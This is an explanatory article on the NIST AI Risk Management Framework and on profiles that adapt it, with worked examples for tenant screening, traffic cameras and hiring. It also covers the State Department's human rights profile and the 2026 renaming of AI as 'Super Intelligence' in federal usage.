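# AI risk profiles built on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

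## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the parts that profiles adapt

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 in January 2023. It lists outcomes for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems to achieve, such as knowing which systems they run and testing them before use. Most of the outcomes are general because NIST wrote them for every sector. A profile is a version of the framework that explains what they mean for one setting, such as a hospital, a bank or a power grid, or for a kind of model that many sectors use.

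NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, works mainly on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Congress directed it to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed the text publicly through three workshops and rounds of comment on a concept paper and two drafts. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), AI needed its own framework because many of its risks differ from those of ordinary software. The data behind a system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, which changes how the system performs. Failures are hard to detect in complex settings. Much of the risk also depends on who operates the system and on the people around it, so it can't be found by inspecting the code.

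The framework is voluntary, and a company that adopts it may apply only some of its outcomes. NIST expects smaller organisations to face different difficulties from large ones. The framework does not replace existing law, and where a sector already has rules on acceptable risk, documentation or disclosure, NIST tells organisations to follow them.

### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition covers both chatbots and programs that rank job applicants.

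NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The consequences may be good or bad, and the framework is meant to help organisations increase the benefits of AI as well as limit the damage. For harmful consequences, NIST calls risk a function of the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood, but does not specify the function. Many risk managers multiply the two. By that rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 1,000 people scores the same as the certain injury of one person. An organisation that gives rare disasters extra weight would rank the first risk higher, and its method would also fit NIST's definition.

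The definition also covers harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, not just to the organisation itself. NIST points out that the people at risk may never use the system. A rejected job applicant is one example.

NIST gives several reasons why such risks are difficult to measure. Experts have not agreed on reliable methods. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. A system that replaces a human decision needs a human baseline, which is hard to construct. The developer of a model often does not know how customers will use it, while the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use, may not know how the developer tested it or what the developer regarded as a serious risk.

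NIST's other central term is trustworthy AI, which it describes through seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable, meaning that it does the job intended for it and keeps doing it;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. These characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a tradeoff but cannot determine how to resolve it, and it leaves the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgement.

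### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The working part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions, divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, assigns responsibility and trains its people | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
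| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, decides whether to proceed and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation and is part of the other three functions, which the organisation can apply to one system at a time. For example, an employer might be considering software to rank job applicants. Under Govern, it makes its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it writes down the software's purpose, the people it will affect and the laws that apply, and then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it checks that the system works as required, which NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Under Manage, it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk, and makes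 sure someone can switch the software off. NIST suggests this order for most users but does not require it. Users should expect to go back and forth between the functions rather than treat the Core as a checklist.

Measure 2.11 shows how much a subcategory can leave open. It reads, in short form, "Fairness and bias … are evaluated and results are documented," but doesn't specify who does the evaluating. It could be the software's vendor, the employer's own staff, or an outside auditor. Measure 1.3 narrows the options slightly by calling for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an expert from another department would qualify.

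Measure 2.11 doesn't specify a test either. The employer could compare the shares of men and women whom the software recommends, or it could compare how often the software wrongly rejects well-qualified men and well-qualified women. The same software can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. Neither comparison would show whether the software is accessible to people with disabilities, and NIST notes that a system may be inaccessible to them even if its predictions are balanced across demographic groups.

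Measure 2.11 also sets no standard to meet. Suppose the employer finds that the software recommends 50% of the men and 35% of the women. Once the employer has recorded that result, it has satisfied the wording of the measure. Whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable depends on employment law, the employer's own policy, or a more specific document that no one has written yet. NIST also publishes a companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which suggests actions for reaching the framework's outcomes, but it is voluntary too, and users choose which suggestions to follow.

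### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

Some subcategories seem to contain a pass mark. Measure 2.6, on safety, calls for a demonstration that the risk remaining in a system "does not exceed the risk tolerance," which is the organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe this tolerance. Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its own, so it sets the limit for the safety test itself unless a law or regulator has already done so.

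An organisation's choice of risk tolerance also affects other parts of the framework. Under Govern 1.3, the organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its risk tolerance. Under Measure 1.3, it consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance." An organisation that tolerates more risk therefore has a less strict standard to meet and can also justify doing less work to check whether it meets it.

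NIST had good reason not to prescribe a risk tolerance, because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and shifts as laws, norms and technology change. A single figure would not suit both a music recommender and a system that helps to steer a car. However, the people who set the tolerance are often not the people who bear the risk. In the hiring example, the employer decides how much error is acceptable, but the applicants bear the consequences. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying a tolerance remain unresolved. It goes further only for extreme cases, such as imminent severe harm, where it says that development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

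Two companies could thus follow the AI RMF conscientiously, test the same product and get the same results, yet reach opposite decisions about releasing it. A profile can make this less likely, though not all profiles may do so, by specifying who should act, which test to use and what result is good enough. The people who write a profile can make these choices because they know the setting, its laws and the harms that matter most there.

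### The change from "AI" to "super intelligence"

Anyone who looks up these documents now will find unfamiliar terms. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material.

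The order changed the term for AI but not what it covers. According to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order relies on the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. It does not alter existing statutes, regulations, contracts or technical documents. A new legal definition may follow, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

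The new term is easy to misread because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Federal agencies now use it for much more ordinary technology. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence". The uses it lists include fraud detection, payments and customer service (OCC, 2026). California's governor, however, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

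NIST began renaming things within a day. The AI programme of its Information Technology Laboratory, which leads work on the AI RMF, became the ITL SI Program, and NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications as the order directed. The name of the framework survived. The programme's page still gives a contact address for the "NIST AI RMF Team", and the menu of NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page still has an entry for the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other names have changed:

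- NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile, is now the Cyber SI Profile, the title that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence uses in NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*.
- A project to write sets of security controls for AI systems, formerly COSAiS, became COSIS on 20 October. On the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency states that it has not altered earlier documents.
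- NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, formerly CAISI, appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments from November.

New publications use the new term from the start. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems as an "SI Report" numbered SP 2400-102. The 2025 edition was NIST AI 100-2. The AI RMF is NIST AI 100-1, so its next version could well have a different name and number.

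### Where the documents stand

That next version had not appeared by early December 2026, as far as NIST's public pages and the autumn's news coverage show. In June, NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, stated that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, *AI RMF 1.0*, a page in NIST's online resource centre, described a revised version as in progress and traced the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028. Until the revision comes out, profiles adapt the January 2023 text.

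The profiles are at different stages. NIST completed one in July 2024, for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It has published a concept note for a future profile on critical infrastructure. It released a preliminary draft of the cybersecurity profile in December 2025 with a 45-day comment period (ClearanceJobs, *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning*, 2025), and held working sessions on it the following spring. For the security controls, it has so far released a concept paper and one annotated outline.

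NIST can also stop mentioning a profile on its website. An archived copy of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page from that January recommends the State Department's profile on human rights as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society. By June 2026, the page no longer mentioned it.

Organizations outside the federal government have also written profiles and similar frameworks. For example, researchers at Berkeley wrote a profile for general-purpose AI models. The table lists the federal documents.

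| Document | Issuer | Date | Audience | Standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Current version; revision under way |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST | July 2024 | Organisations managing the risks of generative AI | Complete; voluntary |
| Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights | State Department | 2024 | Governments, companies, civil society | Absent from NIST's page since at least June 2026 |
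| Control overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | NIST | Concept paper, August 2025; outline, January 2026 | Organisations that use AI systems; AI developers | In development |
| Cyber AI Profile (now Cyber SI Profile) | NIST | December 2025 | Organisations at any stage of adopting AI | Preliminary draft |
| Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure | NIST | April 2026 | Infrastructure operators | Concept note |
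| Supervisory framework for banks' use of SI | OCC | 2026 | Bank examiners | Issued, in the new terminology |

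## What a profile is and how one is made

The AI RMF has only about a page on profiles. It describes three types, all of which could apply to one company. One example is a hypothetical landlord that owns thousands of apartments in the United States and uses a vendor's model to screen applicants. The model reads each applicant's credit report and eviction record, then recommends accepting or rejecting them.

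NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) defines a use-case profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting or application. NIST's two examples are hiring and fair housing. A landlord could learn from a fair housing profile what the framework's general outcomes mean for choosing tenants.

Temporal profiles describe how an organisation manages AI risk at a point in time. The landlord's current profile would record what it does now, and its target profile would set out the outcomes it wants. NIST expects that comparing the two will reveal gaps, which the landlord can then plan to close.

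Cross-sectoral profiles cover models, applications or activities found in many sectors. NIST's examples are large language models (the models behind chatbots), cloud services and acquisition. If the landlord added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, a profile for large language models would apply to both that chatbot and a hospital's.

These types overlap. "Use-case" and "cross-sectoral" describe a profile's subject, while "current" and "target" describe whether it covers the present or the future. A tenant-screening profile can be both a use-case profile and a target profile.

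NIST is less clear about who a profile belongs to. It bases a use-case profile on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". That description fits a profile a landlord writes for itself better than one a trade association writes for thousands of landlords, who will not all tolerate the same amount of risk. The association would have to propose a common limit or let each landlord set its own.

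NIST does not prescribe a template, so that organisations can adapt profiles freely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has written one independently. CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* asks authors to state whether their profile is current or target, who may accept a risk, and what must be true before a system moves to its next stage.

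### The method from the Cybersecurity Framework

Profiles come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary set of cybersecurity outcomes, and have been a key component of it since its first release in 2014, according to NCCoE's *Resources for Applying NIST Frameworks*. NIST's concept paper for the AI RMF proposed the same three parts as the CSF: a Core, profiles, and tiers, which grade how rigorously an organisation manages risk. The published AI RMF dropped only the tiers. At a workshop in October 2022, the head of the CSF programme explained AI profiles using examples of CSF profiles for the smart grid, positioning and timing services, and the financial sector (Pascoe 2022, *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*). The slides listed only use-case and temporal profiles. Cross-sectoral profiles appeared in the final AI RMF three months later.

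Version 2.0 of the CSF is clearer about whose document a profile is. In it, NIST (2024) distinguishes an Organizational Profile, which one organisation writes about itself, from a Community Profile, which sets a baseline of outcomes for many organisations with shared interests. An organisation can use a Community Profile as the starting point for its own target. NIST suggests five steps for an Organizational Profile:

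1. Set the scope. The organisation writes down which systems and threats the profile covers and what it assumes about them. It may write several profiles with different scopes.
2. Gather information, such as policies, legal requirements, priorities and any relevant Community Profile.
3. Create the profile. The organisation chooses outcomes, records its current practices and its goals, and ranks the goals.
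4. Compare the current and target profiles, and write an action plan to close the gaps.
5. Carry out the plan, update the profile, and repeat the steps as often as needed.

In a quick-start guide to this method, NIST (2024) fills in one row of a profile for an imaginary organisation. The row's outcome is that the organisation establishes and applies configuration management practices, which control how its systems are set up and changed. The organisation has a written policy, but its staff follow it informally and some systems have no standard settings. It rates itself 3 out of 5 and gives the outcome high priority. It aims to apply standard settings to every system before release, monitor for unexpected changes, and assign named people to approve or deny each change request.

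Codes in square brackets link these practices and goals to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. CM-2, the control for standard settings, appears on both sides of the row. The organisation already has that control in some form, and the gap is in how consistently staff use it.

That detail matters for the newer idea of having AI write the profiles. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reports that NIST published a draft guide in August with prompts for reviewing policies, describing an organisation's current state and planning its target. An AI tool given only the written policy in NIST's example could easily conclude that the organisation had achieved the outcome, so it would also need evidence of what staff do.

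In *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a guide to Community Profiles, Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone (2024) divide the work into four phases: plan, develop, use and maintain. In the first two, a group of organisations agrees on its audience and scope, identifies the priorities its members share, and decides which CSF outcomes support them. The guide recommends giving each outcome a priority, a reason for that priority, and references to standards or rules that help achieve it, but requires no particular format. It also says the effort to reach consensus is often as valuable as the published profile.

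NCCoE's *A Guide to Creating Community Profiles* is still a draft, and NIST is reviewing comments on it. NIST continues to write Community Profiles. In September 2026, it asked for comments on a draft profile for federal agencies that deploy open radio access networks, a kind of mobile network (*Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies*). NIST's *CSF 2.0 Profiles* page has a spreadsheet template for each kind of profile, though the one for Community Profiles is a draft.

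### A profile for tenant screening

The landlord can apply the same five steps to the AI RMF. It limits the scope to the screening model and leaves out the software that sets its rents. It gathers the vendor's contract, a year of rejection letters, applicants' complaints, and the laws on housing discrimination and credit reports. It then fills in the profile. The table shows three subcategories in shortened form; a real profile would probably cover many more.

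| Subcategory | Current state | Target state | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.11: fairness and bias are evaluated | A spot check of 300 rejections found that 18 relied on another person's eviction record. No one compared groups of applicants. | An outside tester checks every rejection each year and compares error rates by race, sex and disability. No group's rate exceeds 2%. | High |
| Measure 3.3: people can report problems and appeal | Applicants can email the leasing office, which keeps no record of complaints. | Each rejection letter lists the records used and explains how to appeal. A manager decides within five days and holds the apartment until then. | High |
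| Manage 2.4: someone can switch the system off | Only the vendor can disable the model. | The head of leasing can suspend it the same day, and staff know how to screen by hand. | Medium |

Part of the first gap is the difference between the 6% error rate found in the spot check and the 2% target. If the landlord rejects 1,200 applicants a year, about 72 of them lose an apartment because of someone else's record. Meeting the target would cut that to about 24.

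The rest of the gap is that the landlord doesn't know whether the errors fall mainly on one group. The spot check was probably too small to show this. If only 50 of the 300 rejected applicants in the check belonged to a group, one error would give that group an error rate of 2%, and a second would put it over the limit. Checking all 1,200 rejections would give the tester more data, but the smallest groups would still be difficult to judge.

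Even then, the test would detect only one kind of unfairness, as in the hiring example. The landlord might also want to know whether rejected applicants would have paid their rent, but it can't find out because it never rented to them. The landlord's choice of test partly determines which harms it can detect.

Under Manage 1.2, the landlord next ranks its actions by the impact and likelihood of each risk and the resources it has. It starts with appeals, because it already knows that errors occur and can offer appeals without the vendor's help. The fairness test is just as important but will take longer, since the landlord has to find a tester and ask applicants for demographic data. The off switch comes last, because managers can overrule the model's recommendations one at a time until the switch is ready.

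NIST's quick-start guide for the CSF calls for an owner, a deadline and resources for every action. The landlord might therefore give its head of leasing 30 days to start the appeals process, with two managers working on it for half a day each week. Measure 3.3 also calls for using the results of such processes to evaluate the system, so the landlord should count every successful appeal against a wrong record as an error in the fairness test.

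The landlord still chose its own 2% limit, and a competitor could choose 10%. A shared profile could set one limit for all landlords, if the people writing it were willing to.

Who writes a profile for tenant screening would matter more than who writes one for cybersecurity. Pascoe and colleagues define a community as a group of organisations with a common interest in managing cybersecurity risk. Cyberattacks do much of their harm to the organisations attacked, so organisations have reason to set demanding targets. In tenant screening, as in hiring, most of the harm from an error falls on the applicants, who are not members of the landlords' trade association. The AI RMF partly corrects for this. Govern 5.1, for instance, calls for organisations to collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. CSET likewise suggests that profile writers consider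 people whom a system affects indirectly, and a group that simply copied the CSF method could miss those people.

### Six ways to adapt an outcome

The authors of a profile can do six different things with the framework's outcomes, and many profiles will combine several of them:

- Select outcomes. The landlord might leave out Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, because the vendor does that work.
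- Rank them, as the landlord did when it gave the off switch medium priority.
- Interpret them. The landlord turned "fairness and bias" into the share of rejections in each group that relied on a wrong record.
- Add new ones. The landlord could add that applicants learn about the model before they pay an application fee, which no subcategory specifically requires.
- Attach controls or evidence. Staff could compare the date of birth on each eviction record with the applicant's before rejecting anyone, and keep a log to prove that they did.
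- Map them to other rules. The landlord could link Measure 3.3 to the federal law that lets people dispute errors in their credit reports.

Priorities depend on both the setting and who is using the profile. In an example from CSET, the operator of a system gives low priority to Measure 2.2, which covers evaluations that involve human subjects, and high priority to Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring the system in use. The vendor that developed the landlord's model might well reverse that order. A profile for both companies would need two sets of priorities.

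In its quick-start guide for the CSF, NIST calls prioritisation the "defining feature" of a profile. This makes sense in cybersecurity because NIST links the framework's outcomes to a long catalogue of controls, so an organisation that knows which outcomes matter most can look up ways to achieve them. The AI RMF has no comparable catalogue of fairness tests, so two landlords could give Measure 2.11 the same high priority and still run different tests with different limits. For AI, interpreting the outcomes therefore probably does more than ranking them to make organisations' practices alike.

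Mapping does the least to change what an organisation must achieve, but it can save work. A landlord, for example, may find that one appeals process satisfies both the profile and a law.

### Crosswalks, playbooks, overlays and certifiable standards

Several other documents help organisations apply the AI RMF. An archived web page from NIST (2025) lists two of them, the Playbook and the crosswalks, as separate resources.

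A crosswalk matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another without adapting them to a setting. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the AI RMF's subcategories to the organisation's own catalogue of controls and scores the strength of each match. It links Govern 1.1, on understanding and managing legal requirements, to four controls, including a general one for finding and following the laws, regulations and contracts that apply. A landlord and a hospital would get the same four controls, and the landlord would not learn from them which housing laws to follow.

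The Playbook's suggestions are just as general, but NIST invites users to create tailored guidance from them. If the landlord picked the suggestions that suit tenant screening and explained how to apply them, it would be writing part of a profile.

A control overlay starts from a catalogue of security controls instead of the AI RMF's outcomes. It specifies which controls a type of system needs and how to adjust them. Suppose the landlord's profile states that only authorised staff may change the score at which the model rejects an applicant. An overlay would specify the controls that prevent anyone else from changing it.

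ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. *NIST AI RMF*, by the software documentation project arc42, describes the standard as complementary to the AI RMF. The main difference it identifies is that organisations can seek certification under the ISO standard, while the AI RMF provides a process for managing risk. NIST publishes a crosswalk between the two. A certificate could reassure tenants that the landlord manages its AI systematically, but it would not by itself show that the screening model meets the 2% limit.

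### Borderline cases and the Generative AI Profile

NIST prescribes no template, so a document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a profile. The draft CSF guide by Pascoe and colleagues suggests a better test, which is that a Community Profile must at least indicate which CSF functions, categories and subcategories fit the community's priorities. For the AI RMF, that means a profile names a setting, technology or activity, connects its guidance to the AI RMF's outcomes, and uses knowledge of the setting to select, rank, interpret or add to those outcomes.

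By this test, a document can be a profile without being called one. Suppose a landlords' association publishes a screening guide with chapters on Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and explains in each what the main subcategories require of a landlord. Its members could use the guide to write their own targets, just as they would use a profile. Keeping the four functions is not enough, because the Secure Controls Framework's crosswalk also keeps them but tailors nothing. It is harder to decide whether the guide is a profile if the association keeps the four headings but replaces the subcategories with its own requirements. Landlords could follow these requirements but struggle to tell which of NIST's outcomes they had achieved. The financial sector's framework of 230 control objectives is a borderline case.

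A document with "profile" in its title is not a profile if it only gives advice without connecting it to the framework's outcomes. For example, ten tips for fair tenant screening might all be sensible, but a landlord couldn't tell which outcomes they support or which ones they leave out, and couldn't use them to compare its current and target states.

NIST's first cross-sectoral profile was *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile. It followed an order from President Joe Biden and drew on a public working group. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements that a model presents confidently, leaks of private data, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks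 from more advanced systems. Most of the document consists of suggested actions, which NIST groups by subcategory and labels with the risks they address. One is to keep a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST notes that not all of the actions apply to every organisation.

The Generative AI Profile passes the test because NIST interprets the framework's outcomes for a particular technology. If the landlord's chatbot wrongly told applicants that the company does not rent to families with children, the profile would help the landlord recognise this as a known type of failure and find actions to address it. But NIST does not rank the subcategories, and it regards such ranking as the defining feature of a cybersecurity profile.

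NIST's generative AI profile suggests actions for only some of the AI RMF's subcategories, mainly because the working group concentrated on four topics: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST encourages organisations to keep applying the rest of the framework and says it may add more subcategories to the profile later. The absence of a subcategory therefore does not necessarily mean that it matters less for generative AI.

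The profile also leaves its users to set important limits, as the AI RMF does. One of its actions is to establish minimum performance thresholds for a system and review them before approving deployment, but NIST does not supply the thresholds.

Authors also have to keep their profiles consistent with the framework as it changes. Pascoe and colleagues list updates to the CSF among the events that may require changes to a Community Profile, and advise communities to retire profiles that are no longer useful. The same problem will soon arise for AI RMF profiles, because the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. One category in Govern covers workforce diversity, and the Generative AI Profile has several actions under it, each with a code that contains the subcategory's number.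 If NIST deletes or renumbers that category, those codes will no longer match the framework. NIST may also have to change the profile's content, since one of its 12 risks includes the use of generative AI for misinformation campaigns.

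## Use-case profiles for human rights and hiring

In 2024, two federal departments backed adaptations of the AI RMF. The State Department's version keeps the framework's four functions and adds international human rights considerations to them. The Labor Department funded a guide for employers that use AI in hiring. The guide focuses on applicants with disabilities and organises its advice into ten areas of work instead of the four functions.

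Neither document fits the "use-case profile" label perfectly. The State Department calls its profile cross-sectoral because AI can affect human rights in any sector, although it covers one concern rather than one kind of model. The hiring guide covers a single setting but describes itself as a framework.

### The State Department's human rights profile

The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is for governments, companies and civil society groups that design, develop, deploy, use or govern AI. Many people who build AI know little about human rights, and the department wanted to explain the subject in their terms. It also wanted to show policymakers and rights groups where their concerns fit into a technical team's work.

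The norms come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which sets out the rights, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give companies a responsibility to respect them. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously in 2011. Companies meet this responsibility partly through due diligence, which the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) describes as an ongoing process of assessing effects on human rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them. The AI RMF already covers much of this, so the department could attach most of its recommendations to existing subcategories.

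| Function | Main actions the State Department recommends |
|---|---|
| Govern | Publish a policy on AI and human rights. Make human rights due diligence part of ordinary risk management. Train staff, check vendors, and plan how to retire a system that harms people's rights. |
| Map | Consult the people a system could affect. Give the system a specific, finite purpose. Compare it with less risky alternatives, including ones without AI. |
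| Measure | Choose indicators of harm to rights and apply them regularly, with help from independent assessors and affected people. Use qualitative assessments where numbers are hard to get. |
| Manage | Give the most serious risks to rights high priority. Disclose incidents, and offer redress to people whose rights the system has harmed. |

In the AI RMF, NIST asks organisations to consider harm to people but mostly lets them decide which harms matter most. With the profile's list of rights, a company also has to consider privacy, equal protection, freedom of expression, and freedom of assembly and association, even if no customer has complained about them. The department notes that other rights may also be relevant.

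The profile is voluntary and vaguer about measurement than about policy. Under Measure 1.1, for example, the department recommends identifying indicators of risks to human rights but does not name any. Wells (2024), in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, objected to the profile's lack of ambition, writing that it reads as if the United States does not want to lead on AI and human rights.

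### Privacy through the four functions

Suppose a city wants to install cameras at 60 junctions, with software that counts cars and adjusts the traffic lights. The U.S. Department of State warns that people could abuse a vehicle-monitoring system to invade someone's privacy or harass them.

Under Govern, the city adds a privacy impact assessment to its normal approval process (Govern 1.4). It also examines the vendor (Govern 6.1) and might learn that the contract lets the vendor keep and sell the footage.

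Under Map, the city limits the purpose to timing traffic lights, because a broader purpose such as "public safety" could justify almost any later use. It consults residents, some of whom say they would avoid a protest if cameras recorded their number plates. It then compares the cameras with sensors under the road, which count cars without identifying them. The department recommends showing that an AI system suits the task better, on balance, than alternatives that pose less risk to human rights. If the sensors work nearly as well, the city should probably buy them.

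If the city still chooses the cameras, it tests them for privacy under Measure 2.10. The department lists re-identifying people from supposedly anonymous data as a possible harm, so an outside team might try to match the stored trips with parking records. Suppose the team identifies the driver in 90 of 1,000 trips.

Under Manage, the city budgets for ways to reduce that number, such as storing hourly counts instead of individual trips. It tells the public about any leak and names an office that can help people whose privacy the system has violated. If the problem persists, the city follows its plan to shut the system down (Govern 1.7).

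The most useful step is the comparison under Map, because it requires the city to justify using cameras at all. A privacy test alone would only show how intrusive the cameras are. But under the profile, as under the AI RMF, the city must still decide whether identifying 90 drivers in 1,000 trips is acceptable.

### Whether rights can be treated as risks

One objection to the profile is that an organisation may trade an ordinary risk for a benefit, while a human right protects a person even when other people would gain from violating it. Suppose the cameras save 200,000 drivers two minutes each a day, about 6,700 hours, but the police also use them to trace 300 people who attended a protest. If the city added up benefits and harms, the drivers' time might outweigh the harm to the protesters. With twice as many drivers, the case for the cameras would look even stronger, although the protesters'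 rights would be the same.

The U.S. Department of State's profile contains support both for weighing a system's harms against its benefits and for ruling some systems out. It recommends analysing whether a system has a net benefit, and considering the likelihood and size of harms and benefits to human rights. But it also quotes a March 2024 UN resolution that calls on countries to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Under Manage 1.3, it says the risks remaining after treatment should not include "undue risks" to human rights.

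Defenders of the profile can reply that much of its ranking only determines what an organisation does first. The department takes this approach from the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, under which a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe and likely ones, then move on to the rest.

They can also point out that human rights law involves some weighing. It prohibits torture under all circumstances but allows governments to limit privacy and expression when the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A limit is hard to call necessary if a less intrusive method would work, so the profile's comparison with alternatives is a similar test.

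Avoiding AI can also harm human rights. While the department was preparing its guidance, Castro urged it, in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*, to emphasise the risk of inaction. The final profile includes some possible benefits, such as using AI to find signs of forced labour.

These replies work well for ranking but less well for the net-benefit test, which the department took from White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI rather than from a human rights document. The test is compatible with human rights if it is an extra requirement, so that a system that violates rights fails no matter how useful it is, but not if a large enough benefit can excuse the violation. The reference to "undue risks" suggests that the department meant the test as an extra requirement. However, the department does not define "undue", and an organisation that wanted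 to excuse a violation by pointing to the benefits could probably find support in the text.

A human rights approach also covers responsibility for a harm, which a calculation of likelihood and severity leaves out. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* advises organisations to work out whether they cause a harm, contribute to it or are merely linked to it, and what leverage they have to address it. In the traffic example, the police cause the harm by tracing the protesters. The city contributes by giving the police the data, and the vendor may only be linked to the harm. The vendor could use its leverage by refusing to add a search by number plate.

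### A hiring framework for employers

The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT) published the AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework in September 2024, two months after the State Department's profile came out. The Labor Department's disability employment office funds PEAT, and a private company manages it. According to the Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor announces framework to help employers promote inclusive hiring*, PEAT and the disability office wrote the framework in collaboration with NIST and based it on the AI RMF.

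The hiring profile is mainly for employers that buy hiring software. PEAT's slides in NILG's *Navigating Inclusion* (2024), a webinar for equal employment specialists, list several ways such software can harm applicants. It may write job requirements that have nothing to do with the job, assess people by their speech or facial expressions, or use old data that includes few people with disabilities to predict who will succeed.

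PEAT divides the employer's work into ten focus areas. The table draws on summaries by three law firms: Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Provides Employers with New 10-Step Roadmap to Avoid AI*; Forman, Glasser and Green's *U.S. Department of Labor Publishes New "AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework"*; and Proskauer's *DOL Issues Framework to Guide Employers Using AI Recruiting and Hiring Tools*.

| Focus area | What the employer does |
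|---|---|
| 1. Legal requirements | Finds the discrimination, accessibility and privacy laws that apply |
| 2. Staff roles | Assigns responsibility, trains staff and seeks advice from people with disabilities |
| 3. Inventory | Records each tool's purpose, expected benefits, accessibility and level of risk |
| 4. Vendors | Asks how the vendor dealt with bias and whether disabled applicants can use the tool |
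| 5. Impacts | Compares benefits and risks, with help from job seekers and independent assessors |
| 6. Accommodations | Lets applicants request another way to apply, and responds promptly |
| 7. Explainable AI | Tells applicants in plain language what the tool does and how the employer uses it |
| 8. Human oversight | Decides when staff may use the tool and trains them to interpret its results |
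| 9. Incidents | Plans for failures and lets applicants appeal |
| 10. Monitoring | Checks the tool and the accommodations regularly, and replaces the tool if necessary |

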